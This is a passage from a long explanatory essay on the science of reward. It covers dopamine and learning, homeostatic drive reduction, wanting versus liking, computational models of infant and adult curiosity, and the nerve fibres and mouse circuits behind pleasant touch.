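Nobody has repeated these circuit experiments in people, because they require genetically modifying brain cells, so the human evidence is less precise. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues gave volunteers either a drug that raises dopamine levels or one that blocks dopamine receptors. Those who took the dopamine-raising drug were more likely to choose the options that won money. In 2016 Kenneth Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine in the brains of patients who played an investment game during surgery for Parkinson's disease. Dopamine levels reflected both how each result compared with what the patient expected and how other bets would have turned out. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* describes an experiment in which volunteers played for money in one type of scanner and another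 type measured their dopamine release. Activity in the regions that produce and receive dopamine correlated with the amount released.

This evidence and the animal work make it likely that dopamine helps people learn from reward, but they do not establish which learning rule people use. Numbers from mice may also not apply to people. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.53 per second, a reward ten seconds away is worth less than 0.2% of its immediate value, and people who save for a pension cannot be discounting everything that steeply. Campbell and colleagues suggest that cells with different discount factors may together produce the gentler discounting seen in behaviour.

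### Where the reward itself might come from

The dopamine debate is about how animals learn from R, not about what makes R positive for sugar and negative for a burn. Jeong and colleagues assumed that sugar is innately rewarding to mice, and Campbell and colleagues avoided the question in their main experiments by using light. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place.

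Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a theory that divides the brain into two parts. An essay in the magazine Asterisk presents the theory sympathetically. The learning part includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. It produces little of use at first and acquires its knowledge and skills during life. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution has fixed most of its wiring. It controls innate reactions and sends the learning part its rewards.

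Byrnes argues that the steering part needs its own senses. Genes cannot specify which cells in a baby's cortex will come to represent bananas, because that depends on what she sees and tastes. But they can build a simple detector for sweetness or sudden movement and connect it directly to a reaction. The superior colliculus, a region of the brainstem, responds to some visual threats this way, so a mouse will run from a dark shape expanding overhead without first learning what a hawk is.

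It is harder to explain how innate circuits could reward something a person has to learn about, such as a visit to grandmother. Byrnes thinks that circuits in the learning part, which he calls thought assessors, learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. Suppose sugar on a boy's tongue makes him salivate. A thought assessor learns which cortical activity comes before the salivation. Eventually it responds to his grandmother's biscuit tin, and then to the thought of visiting her. The steering part can use this prediction to reward the plan, although none of the steering part's cells represent grandmothers or tins.

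It is well established that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits for hunger, thirst, temperature and defence that work with little or no training, and that the hypothalamus communicates with the dopamine system. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The *Asterisk* essay argues that this supports Byrnes's view, since a built-in teacher would need many specialised parts. The support is weak, because some of those cell types may control breathing or hormones rather than reward.

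In young songbirds, dopamine cells respond to whether a note came closer to the song the bird learned from an older bird. The response shrinks when the bird sings to a potential mate. So a brain can generate a reward signal by comparing a sound with a memory, without food or any other external reward.

The rest is Byrnes's hypothesis, including the claims that the cortex and striatum begin with almost no useful content, that the two parts divide so cleanly, and that there are hundreds or thousands of thought assessors. The *Asterisk* essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details". If it is right, innate rewards depend on particular circuits that researchers could find without first watching what people choose, though the theory does not yet list them.

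### Reward as a return to balance

For bodily needs, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a more exact rule. They revive Hull's idea that reducing a drive is rewarding, and define a homeostatic drive as the distance between the body's present state and its preferred state, or set point. If hᵢ is the current level of something the body regulates, such as water or temperature, and hᵢ* is its set point, the drive is

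D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H stands for all the levels together, and n and m determine how steeply the drive grows. The reward for an outcome K, which changes the levels, is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

If water is the only variable, with a set point of 10, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from 10. An animal at level 6 has a drive of 4² = 16. A drink of 3 units takes it to level 9, where the drive is 1, so the reward is 16 − 1 = +15. From level 9, the same drink takes the animal past the set point to 12, where the drive is 4, so the reward is 1 − 4 = −3.

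Unlike a fixed reward, this reward for water depends on how much the animal needs it. The drink is worth +33 to an animal at water level 3, and each successive sip is worth less. The reward can also depend on other needs. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drink at water level 6 is still worth +15 if the animal lacks nothing else, but only about +6.6 if its food level is also 4 units below the set point.

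The rule might seem to encourage an animal to make itself thirsty for the sake of drinking. But falling from level 9 to 6 costs 15, and a later drink only earns the 15 back. With discounting, the loss comes first and counts for more, so the animal is better off staying near the set point. In general, the discounted sum of rewards from time 0 is

Σ γᵗ[D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)] = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗD(Hₜ₊₁)

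The first term on the right is fixed, so maximising total reward also minimises the discounted total of future drive. This no longer holds if γ is 1, because all the gains and losses between the start and the end cancel out. An animal that nearly dies of thirst before recovering then gets the same total reward as one that stayed comfortable.

The rule can also explain why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, rats heard or saw a cue before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature largely disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to compensate in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern in a simulated animal that learned from drive reduction.

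Dopamine release depends partly on bodily needs. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either food or sugar solution and then choose between the two. Dopamine release fell for whichever one the rats had just filled up on, and returned to its earlier pattern when they were hungry again. This fits the rule but does not show that the brain calculates a distance from a set point.

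Taste complicates this, because food becomes rewarding long before the body has absorbed it. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates from taste how much a mouthful will reduce the drive. This estimate can be wrong, which may be why calorie-free sweeteners can be rewarding. The rule also leaves out rewards that meet no obvious bodily need. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) treat internal rewards for exploring as an addition to the theory.

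### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, began to separate wanting from liking in the 1980s. Liking is the pleasure of having something, and wanting is the motivation to get it. Since rats cannot report pleasure, he measured liking by their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and human babies react similarly.

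Many scientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure when Berridge and Terry Robinson tested the idea by destroying nearly all the dopamine in the striatum of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But they still licked their lips as much as normal rats when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Later, Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues studied mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels. These mice ran more directly to a sweet reward but showed no more signs of liking it. The brain also produces opioids, and a tiny injection of an opioid drug into one small area of the nucleus accumbens did make rats lick their lips more in response to sugar. Injections into much of the surrounding tissue made rats eat more without liking the sugar more.

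Wanting can also change without new learning. In 2013 Berridge and Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) taught rats that one lever signalled a squirt of intensely salty water into the mouth, and the rats came to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that created a severe need for salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although every squirt they had tasted had been unpleasant. A simple temporal-difference learner would have kept avoiding the lever until it had tasted the salt again. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to cover how present needs alter values an animal has already learned.

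The facial expressions are the weakest part of the argument, because rats still make them after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the rest of the brain. Lip-licking could therefore be a reflex without pleasure. Berridge replies that in intact animals the expressions depend on more than the taste itself. For example, rats lick their lips more at sugar when they are hungry, and gape at it if they have come to associate it with nausea.

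In humans, the evidence on whether dopamine causes pleasure is mixed. People with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine but tend to rate sweet tastes as highly as other people do. But Laura Ferreri and colleagues found in 2019 that volunteers enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine, and less after taking one that blocks it. Matan Cohen and Shir Atzil, psychologists in Jerusalem, reject the pleasure-centred account of both dopamine and opioids. According to AlphaGalileo's *Brain’s Reward System May Be About Energy, Not Pleasure, Study Finds*, they think that dopamine mobilises the body to meet a demand and that opioids calm it afterwards. They point out that both chemicals are also active during stress, pain and immune responses. Their paper reinterprets existing evidence, so it does not overturn Berridge's experiments.

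If Berridge is right, the pleasure something brings need not be what draws a person to it, so the claim that people aim at reward needs to be more specific. Terry Robinson and Berridge think this happens in addiction. Repeated use makes the wanting system more sensitive to the drug and its cues, so a smoker may crave cigarettes more each year while enjoying them less.

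## Curiosity

Rats learn their way around mazes even when they find no food there, and well-fed, comfortable monkeys keep themselves busy. They would have little reason to do so if reward came only from meeting bodily needs, as in Hull's theory. Psychologists attribute much of this behaviour to curiosity, but they disagree about whether curiosity needs its own reward signal or comes from the way animals learn.

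### Learning without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, psychologists at Berkeley, ran three groups of rats through a maze day after day. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* summarises the results. Rats that found food at the end from day 1 made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found food went on making many. A third group found no food until day 11, and their errors fell sharply on day 12. According to a textbook hosted by the University of Central Florida, these rats had by then caught up with the first group. Tolman concluded that they had formed a map of the maze earlier but had no reason to use it until there was food. He called this latent learning.

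A simple temporal-difference learner could not do what the rats did. Without food, its prediction errors are all zero, so it learns nothing for ten days. Once food appears, it needs many runs to learn the route. The rats must have learned something besides value, such as which turn leads where.

This doesn't show that the rats found exploring rewarding, since they may have learned the layout just by being there. Critics also pointed out that the experimenters took each rat out of the maze when it reached the end, which may have been a small reward.

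Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer found better evidence of a motive in 1950. They gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles with parts such as a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys repeatedly took the puzzles apart and got better at it, without being given food for it. When the researchers later added food, the monkeys did worse. According to *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014), the term "intrinsic motivation" was first used to describe the "manipulation drive" that Harlow's team proposed.

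Animals also learn actions that have no natural connection to the outcome, which is harder to explain as an automatic tendency to handle whatever has moving parts. In 1953 Robert Butler trained monkeys to choose the correct panel to open a window and look out. The view often included other monkeys, so it may have been a social reward. But Baldassarre and colleagues also describe mice that learned actions which only produced a click or moved the cage floor. Neither outcome met a bodily need or provided company.

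Some of Hull's followers responded by adding a drive to explore. Thirst corresponds to a measurable lack of water, but nobody had identified what a monkey lacks when it wants to look out of a window. Theorists have to specify what a curiosity drive rewards before they can test it.

### Five candidate rewards

Novelty is the simplest candidate. One common formula is

R = 1/√n

where n is the number of times a baby has met the thing in question. The first meeting earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

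Another candidate is prediction error. Here this means an error about what will happen, whereas the error that dopamine cells seem to carry is about reward. If x is what the baby observes and x̂ is what she predicted, the reward is

R = |x − x̂|

When the outcomes are separate events, researchers often use surprise instead, defined as −log₂ p, where p is the probability she gave to the event that occurred. An event she thought had a one in four chance has 2 bits of surprise, and an event she was certain of has none.

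Information gain measures how much an observation changes her beliefs:

R = Σ p_new(x) log₂[p_new(x)/p_old(x)], summed over every possible outcome x

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shape that can appear in any of four places on a screen. A baby starts by giving each place a probability of 25%. When the shape appears at the top left, she might raise that place to 40% and lower the others to 20%. The event carried 2 bits of surprise, but her information gain is only about 0.08 bits, so an event can be quite surprising and still teach her very little.

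Learning progress is the rate at which her predictions improve. If Eₜ is the size of her prediction error at time t, then

R = Eₜ₋₁ − Eₜ

This reward is positive when her errors shrink and negative when they grow. It has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's reward for drinking, with error in place of thirst.

Finally, empowerment measures how much her actions can influence what she observes next:

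R = max I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the number of bits that her action A reveals about her next observation S′, and the maximum is over all the probabilities with which she could choose each action. If a toy has four buttons and each plays a different note, her empowerment is 2 bits. It is zero if all four play the same note or if each press plays a random note, because her choice of button then makes no difference.

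Baldassarre and colleagues separate motives for gaining knowledge from motives for gaining competence. Learning progress can be either kind of motive, depending on whether E measures bad predictions or bad performance. A baby who can predict exactly how her spoon will miss her mouth has nothing left to learn about its path, but she can still get better at feeding herself.

### A predictable, a random and a learnable toy

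Suppose a baby has three boxes, each with four coloured lights. Each time she presses a box's lid, one of its lights comes on. The first box always shows green, which she already knows. The second shows a colour at random. The third goes through the colours in a fixed order, which she can learn. Her error is 1 minus the probability she gave to the colour that appeared.

| Press | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
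|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, predictable box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error, random box | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Error, learnable box | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Progress, learnable box | – | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If prediction error is her reward, she gets 4.5 from six presses of the random box and 1.85 from six of the learnable box. Her errors on the random box never shrink, so she gets the most reward by pressing it forever. AI researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a program that seeks prediction error can get stuck watching a screen that shows random images.

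If learning progress is her reward, the random box gives her none because her error on it never changes. The predictable box gives her none either. She presses the learnable box until she has mastered it, and then has no reason to stay with any of the three. Her total progress on any box is limited because it equals her first error minus her latest one. Once she has mastered the learnable box, this total stays at 0.75 however many more times she presses it.

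Information gain gives a similar result. She may learn from the random box at first, while she is finding out that it is random. Once she is sure that each colour has a probability of 25%, another flash still carries 2 bits of surprise but doesn't change her beliefs. If novelty were her reward, she would go round all three boxes in turn, because novelty doesn't depend on whether she can learn from them.

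Learning progress is harder to measure than it looks in the table. If the baby is certain of one colour each time, her error on the random box jumps between 0 and 1, and a lucky guess after a wrong one looks like a big improvement. She has to average her error over several presses to see that she isn't improving. She also has to try a box before she can tell whether she is making progress, so learning progress alone can't explain why she first picks up a new toy.

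### What infants attend to

In 2012 Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin tested 72 infants aged seven and eight months. The infants watched objects appear from boxes on a screen, and a computer model estimated how probable each event was, given the events before it. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. The researchers named this the Goldilocks effect. A later analysis by the same team found the effect in individual infants too, which matters because an average over many infants can show a pattern that no single infant follows.

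The result counts against a simple preference for surprise. It is weaker evidence for learning progress, because the experiment measured how probable the events were, not how much the infants learned from them. De Boer and colleagues add that the ideal level of complexity probably differs between children and changes as a child learns.

In 2020 Francesco Poli and colleagues separated these quantities more directly, in a study of 50 eight-month-old infants. A shape appeared in the middle of a screen and then in one of four corners. In some sequences it always went to the same corner, and in others it went there on 80% or 60% of trials. The researchers used a statistical model to calculate the surprise, predictability and information gain of each trial. Information gain was the best predictor of attention. The infants tended to look away when they had little left to learn about where the shape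 would go.

de Boer and colleagues combined these infants with 40 others who had done the same task. Again, the infants looked longer when a trial offered more information, and surprise made no clear difference. But they also looked longer when a sequence had been less predictable, which the earlier study had not found. They turned to the shape about 180 milliseconds faster when it appeared in its usual corner, so they had learned something about where it would go.

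Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson let infants handle the objects as well as look at them. In their 2015 study of 110 eleven-month-olds, some infants saw a toy seem to pass through a solid wall, while others saw the wall stop it. The researchers then showed them that the toy made a sound. Only the infants who had seen the impossible event showed clear signs of having learned which object made the sound. They also explored that toy for longer than a new one. Infants tended to bang a toy that had seemed to pass through the wall, and to drop a toy that had seemed to float in the air. A general preference for novelty would not explain why their actions suited the particular surprise they had seen.

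### From infant curiosity to later intelligence

de Boer and colleagues also tested whether infants who are more curious do better later. They scored each infant at eight months by how closely looking time followed information gain, and gave the same children an intelligence test at three and a half. Of the 90 infants in the original sample, 60 had usable data from both ages.

In the main analysis, which they had registered in advance, the researchers tested for a straight-line relation between the curiosity score and IQ and found no good evidence of one (p = 0.27). They had also decided, before looking at the data, to use a more flexible model that allowed a curved relation. With this model they found a relation (p = 0.006), and the curiosity score explained about 22% of the variation in IQ, compared with only 10% for a simpler curve. When they split the children into thirds by curiosity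 score, they found a relation only in the most curious third, which had just 20 children.

This evidence is only tentative, because flexible models can fit accidental patterns in a small sample. The sample was also mostly white and middle-class, and in 93% of families at least one parent had higher education. Even a real relation wouldn't show that curiosity raises intelligence. The researchers suggest that curious infants may prompt their parents to talk to them more, but a third factor, such as inherited ability, could affect both scores.

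### What looking time shows about reward

How long an infant looks at something is some evidence of what holds her attention, but weaker evidence that she finds the sight rewarding. In an influential account proposed by the Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov, an infant looks at something until her mental picture of it matches what she sees. On this account, she may look longer at a complicated pattern simply because the match takes longer.

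This explanation fits some of the evidence better than the rest. De Boer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that how quickly infants tire of a repeated picture correlates with how fast they process information, but not with how closely their looking follows information gain. The curiosity score therefore measures something other than slow processing. It could still reflect an automatic response, since the brainstem can direct the eyes to some events without learning from reward.

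A better test of whether a sight is rewarding is whether an infant will learn an arbitrary action to see it. In 1969 Einar Siqueland and Clement DeLucia gave four-month-olds a dry teat connected to a projector. The infants sucked harder when doing so made a picture brighter, but not when it made the picture fade, so the picture was not just exciting them into sucking. A sight can therefore work as a reward at four months, although some of its appeal could have been learned by then. The experiment does not show whether the infants were after novelty, information or just brightness.

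### Learning progress in adults

Earlier attempts to find evidence that learning progress guides adults' choices had largely failed. In 2014 Adrien Baranes and colleagues let adults choose freely among 64 games and asked them how much they were improving. Their answers did not predict which game they chose next. The adults generally preferred new games and moved from easier games to harder ones.

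Because people may be poor judges of their own improvement, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, estimated it from their guesses in an online game. Each of the 55 adults chose one of three cartoon characters, which hid behind a hedge, and then clicked where they thought it would reappear. One character's position varied widely around a fairly stable spot. Another kept close to one spot, but the spot often moved. The third was in between. Participants could switch characters whenever they liked and earned nothing for a correct guess.

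They were less likely to leave a character while their guesses were improving. A typical increase in learning progress (one standard deviation) lowered the likelihood of switching by about 12%. They tended to switch to characters that were newer to them and to those that offered more expected progress. Novelty had the larger effect, but its effect faded as the game went on. Most did not get better at predicting the very noisy character, and they tended to like it least.

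People might also have stayed because they enjoy being right, since learning progress is high when a good guess follows a bad one. This doesn't easily explain the effect on switching, because expected progress was highest for characters whose last appearance the person had predicted badly. Poli and colleagues defined it as the last error minus the error the person should expect next. The experiment is reasonable evidence that learning progress guides some adult choices, at least among students in a game without prizes. But it doesn't show that progress is an innate reward, because adults have had years to learn that getting better at things is useful.

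### Curiosity without a separate reward

A learner might seek out informative things without any signal that rewards it for doing so. Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity-based learning in infants*, built a computer model that works this way. It is a small artificial neural network that tries to reproduce whatever picture it receives. If i is the input and o is the network's output, the standard learning rule changes each connection by

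Δw = η(i − o)o(1 − o)

where η (eta) is the learning rate. The term i − o is the mismatch between the picture and the network's version of it. The term o(1 − o) measures how ready the network is to change. It is largest when o is 0.5 and close to zero when o is near 0 or 1.

Twomey and Westermann propose that a curious infant picks whatever makes (i − o)o(1 − o) largest, because she will learn most from it. A smaller mismatch (i − o) can produce more learning than a larger one. If i is 1 and o is 0.05, the mismatch is 0.95 but the product is only about 0.045. If i is 0.9 and o is 0.5, the mismatch is 0.4 but the product is 0.1, so the network learns more than twice as much.

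They tested the idea on eight drawings of imaginary animals that ten-month-olds had seen in earlier experiments. The network chose the order in which it studied the drawings, and the researchers then measured how well it had learned the category, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The median score was 0.97 with the curiosity rule, 0.91 when the network always picked the drawing least like the last one, 0.77 when it used only the mismatch, and 0.75 when it used only its readiness to change. A fixed order that the researchers had designed to maximise the differences between drawings did slightly better than the curiosity rule, scoring 0.99.

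The model shows that a system can prefer informative things by using quantities its learning rule already calculates. Twomey and Westermann say that "reward" is part of the algorithm. But the network never learns from its curiosity score. It calculates the score for every drawing still available, picks the drawing with the highest score and starts again. This could explain which of several toys in view an infant looks at. It does not explain how the infants with the projector learned to suck harder, or how Butler's monkeys learned which panel opened the window. In those cases, what the infants and monkeys saw changed how they acted later, as a reward signal does in the standard theory.

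Latent learning fits this kind of model well, since the rats learned the maze without food. A full account may need both a process that learns about the world whenever possible and a reward that brings the animal to places where it can learn.

### Curiosity about one question

Most curious AI programs have a separate reward, Rᴵ, for novelty, prediction error or something similar. Their designers add it to the ordinary reward, so the total becomes Σ γᵏ(Rₜ₊ₖ₊₁ + Rᴵₜ₊ₖ₊₁). Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, argue that this approach leaves out much of what people mean by curiosity. They study specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, such as who committed the murder in a detective story.

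They give curiosity five properties. A curious person takes steps to find the answer, and stops wanting it once she has it. She also loses interest if something distracts her. Over the longer term, she seeks out things that make her curious, and her questions tend to build on what she already knows. A simple novelty bonus doesn't reproduce the first two properties. It rewards the agent after it has seen something new, which encourages it to return to the same place. By contrast, a reader who wants to know who the murderer is turns to the last chapter instead of rereading the page that raised the question.

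Experiments support several of these properties. People will spend a token or wait to see the answer to a trivia question, and some will even risk an electric shock to satisfy their curiosity. In one study, putting a trivia question beside a lift and the answer in the stairwell led more people to take the stairs. In another, people offered the solution to a puzzle straight away made more effort to get it than people offered it a day later. In 2022 Jasmin Perez and Feigenson found that infants took a special interest in a toy that had seemed to pass through a wall, but lost that interest once they saw an explanation, such as a hole in the wall.

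A better bonus can meet part of the objection. Suppose a girl hears something rattle in a closed drawer and thinks it is equally likely to be any of four things. Looking inside will give her 2 bits of information, and looking again will give her none. If she can plan ahead and is rewarded for information gain, she has a reason to go to the drawer and no reason to stay once she has looked. This works only if we count what she knows, as well as where she is, as part of her situation. Ady and colleagues similarly note that people rarely return to an earlier state of knowledge.

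Information gain explains less well which questions she cares about. Ten random digits of a stranger's phone number contain about 33 bits, but she would much rather look in the drawer. Information gain also fails to explain why people made less effort to get the puzzle solution after a day, since the solution contained as much information as before. These cases suggest that attention and existing interests affect how much a person values a given amount of information.

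People's taste for mysteries is hard to explain with a different theory, drive reduction, in which an unanswered question is an unpleasant state, like thirst, and the answer relieves it. If that were right, buying a detective novel would make as little sense as getting thirsty for the sake of a drink. People do buy them, so either the unanswered question is partly pleasant or the answer brings more than relief.

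In Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, the researchers describe a program that seeks out questions although its environment never gives it a reward. It moves around a grid of 121 squares. One square makes it curious, and it then heads for a target that the designers have chosen at random. The program keeps lasting values V for the squares, and has temporary values V_c that guide it to the current target and disappear when it arrives. The temporary values are never positive. The lasting values change according to the error

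δ = R + γV(x′) − [V(x) + V_c(x)]

where x is the square it is leaving and x′ the one it is entering. After 5,000 steps, the square that made it curious had the highest lasting value, and the target squares had gained little. The program had learned to seek out the place where questions arose and not the places where it had found answers.

Although R is always zero here, the program has something very like a reward. If V_c is −5 and all the lasting values are zero, the error is 0 + 0 − (0 − 5) = +5, the same as a reward of 5 would produce. So the design only moves the reward from finding the answer to becoming curious. The designers also told the program when to be curious and where the answer was, and working those out is the hardest part of the problem.

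### Curiosity in the reward system

If curiosity has its own reward, that reward might act through the same circuits as food. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose between two targets. One led to a cue that revealed how much water was coming, and the other to a cue that revealed nothing. The choice had no effect on the amount of water, yet the monkeys came to prefer the informative cue. Dopamine cells that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of finding out how much was coming. But because the information was about water, its appeal may have come from the water.

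Human studies avoid this problem by using facts that lead to no other reward. Ady and colleagues describe two brain-imaging experiments, one with trivia questions and the other with blurred pictures. In both, the striatum responded more strongly when people saw the answer or the clear picture than when they saw something unrelated. But the striatum also responds to relief from pain, so people could have found the answer pleasant or been relieved to stop wondering. Neither experiment tested whether the response followed learning progress. When Poli and colleagues published their study in 2022, nobody knew whether learning progress activates reward circuits.

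A theory based on a single reward signal would also have to explain why payment sometimes reduces curiosity. If a bonus for curiosity simply adds to other rewards, paying people to solve puzzles should make them at least as keen as before. In 2010 Kou Murayama and colleagues paid volunteers for doing well at a stopwatch game, then stopped paying them. Afterwards, these volunteers chose to play less in their free time than volunteers who had never expected money, and their striatum responded less to success. The money may have changed what they thought the game was for. Alternatively, they may have compared the unpaid game with the paid one and been disappointed, and a learner that tracks expected reward could make the same comparison.

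## Pleasant touch

Human skin contains nerve fibres that respond to a slow caress, and mice have similar fibres that can activate the dopamine system. When a father strokes his baby's back, she may therefore find it rewarding without having learned to. But people can find the same stroke disgusting if it comes from the wrong person, which is hard to explain if the reward for gentle touch is fixed.

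### Fibres that respond to a caress

Fast nerve fibres called A-beta fibres carry most of the information about where and how hard something touches the skin. Hairy skin also contains C-tactile afferents, which are much thinner and slower. Their signals travel at about a metre per second, so a touch on the wrist takes most of a second to reach the spinal cord. These fibres can therefore register a caress, but they can't guide quick movements such as catching a falling cup.

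*Tactile C fibers and their contributions to pleasant sensations* reports that C-tactile afferents respond to forces as small as 0.3 millinewtons, about the weight of a grain of rice. Slow strokes with a fingertip or soft brush made them fire at peaks of about 50 to 80 impulses per second. Similar fibres that signal pain need more force and fire only a few impulses when the skin is brushed. Ellingsen, Leknes and colleagues (2016), in *The Neurobiology Shaping Affective Touch*, report that C-tactile afferents fire most when the object touching the skin is close to skin temperature.

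In 2009 Line Löken and colleagues recorded from single nerve fibres in volunteers' forearms while a machine drew a soft brush across the skin at different speeds. The C-tactile afferents fired most at 1 to 10 centimetres per second, and volunteers also rated these speeds the most pleasant. The A-beta fibres fired more as the brush moved faster, so their firing did not match the ratings.

Researchers often describe the ratings with a curve of this form:

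P(v) = P₀ − c(log₁₀ v − log₁₀ v₀)²

Here v is the speed of the stroke, v₀ is the speed rated highest, P₀ is the rating at that speed, and c sets how quickly the rating falls on either side of v₀. If v₀ is 3 cm/s, a stroke at 0.3 or 30 cm/s is ten times slower or faster than v₀, and its rating is lower than P₀ by c. At 1 cm/s, the rating is lower by less than a quarter of c.

A match between two averages doesn't show that the fibres cause the pleasure. Sailer, Hausmann and Croy (2020), in *Pleasantness Only?*, note that firing and pleasantness match often but not always. *Touch perceptions across skin sites* found that people rated strokes at 30 cm/s as clearly less pleasant than strokes at 3 cm/s on the forehead, arm, shin and thigh, but not on the palm, which has few C-tactile afferents. This fits the idea that the fibres contribute to pleasure in hairy skin. But people also enjoyed slow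 strokes on the palm, so touch can be pleasant with little input from C-tactile afferents.

Patients with unusual nerve damage give more direct evidence. In 2002 Håkan Olausson and colleagues studied a woman who had lost her A-beta fibres but kept her C fibres. She felt slow brushing on her forearm as a faint, pleasant pressure. Such patients describe the sensation only vaguely, so Pawling, Cannon and colleagues (2017), in *C-tactile afferent stimulating touch carries a positive affective value*, doubted that ratings alone were a good measure. They also recorded facial muscle activity in healthy volunteers. Slow strokes on the forearm activated a muscle used in smiling more than fast strokes did.

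In 2019 Andrew Marshall and colleagues tested patients before and after surgeons cut the spinothalamic tract, a bundle of fibres in the spinal cord, on one side to relieve cancer pain. The operation greatly reduced sensations of pain, temperature and itch, but the patients found stroking as pleasant as before. This is hard to explain if C-tactile signals reach the brain through that tract, as Ellingsen and colleagues thought probable. Either the signals have another route to the brain, or adults can enjoy being stroked without them.

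### Switching on touch neurons in mice

People's ratings show that they like being stroked, but not that they learn from it. Experiments on mice test this more directly, because researchers can activate particular touch neurons and see whether the animal changes its behaviour to get more stimulation.

Much of this work concerns neurons with a receptor called Mrgprb4. *The functional and anatomical dissection of somatosensory subpopulations using mouse genetics* reports that these neurons make up at most 2% of the small sensory neurons, supply only hairy skin, and have endings that resemble those of human C-tactile afferents. Researchers at Caltech had found that gentle stroking activates them.

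In *Touch neurons underlying dopaminergic pleasurable touch and sexual receptivity*, Elias, Succi and colleagues (2023) engineered mice whose Mrgprb4 neurons fired when blue light shone on their backs. The mice lowered their backs into a posture like the one females adopt during mating, although they were alone. This could have been a reflex, so the team tested whether the mice would seek the light. They shone it in only one chamber of a pen, according to Columbia University's *Research from the Abdus-Saboor Lab Published in Cell*. The mice came to prefer that chamber, which is good evidence of reward because a chamber has no built-in connection to stroking.

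Activating the neurons also released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. When the researchers killed the neurons, female mice became aggressive towards males that tried to mount them and released less dopamine during these encounters. *Peripheral Neuronal Encoding Of Pleasurable Social Touch*, a thesis from the same project, found that the neurons were also necessary for normal touch between females, so their role is not only sexual.

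*Origins of Pleasurable Touch Traced from Skin to Brain in Mice* (Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, 2023) outlines the signal's probable route. The skin neurons connect to cells in the spinal cord, which connect to the brainstem. From there the signal reaches the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine cells, and then the nucleus accumbens.

Other groups have found similar effects with different methods. *The impact of C-tactile low-threshold mechanoreceptors on affective touch and social interactions* describes a drug that activated another population of gentle-touch neurons in mice. The mice came to prefer the place where they had received the drug, and it also drew them more strongly to surfaces at about 30°C. *Sensation of pleasant touch* (Hu and Hu, 2022) discusses experiments by Liu and colleagues on PROK2, a molecule that carries signals from touch neurons to the spinal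 cord. Mice without PROK2 in these neurons still reacted to pain and itch but, unlike normal mice, did not learn to prefer a place where experimenters had stroked them.

These experiments are better evidence of reward than of pleasure. In *How the brain rewards pleasurable physical touch*, Amaury François, a neurobiologist not involved in the Mrgprb4 work, told Drug Discovery News that dopamine signals reward and that escaping danger is rewarding without being pleasant. A mouse might return to the chamber because the light relieved some discomfort.

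The experiments also do not prove that the reward is innate. The adult mice had grown up with mothers who licked, warmed and fed them, so they could have learned to like stroking because it came with milk. Newborn rats have had less time to learn this, and within days of birth they come to prefer a smell paired with stroking. But for about the first ten days they also come to prefer a smell paired with a mild electric shock, so a preference learned at this age is poor evidence that they find stroking pleasant.

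People may not have the same circuit. Drug Discovery News reports that humans have no Mrgprb4 neurons, though they do have related ones, and the Zuckerman Institute claims only some similarity between these neurons and C-tactile afferents. Researchers cannot yet activate a person's C-tactile afferents alone and see whether the person learns to seek the sensation. They also do not know whether signals from these fibres reach dopamine cells by a similar route.

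### Oxytocin and opioids

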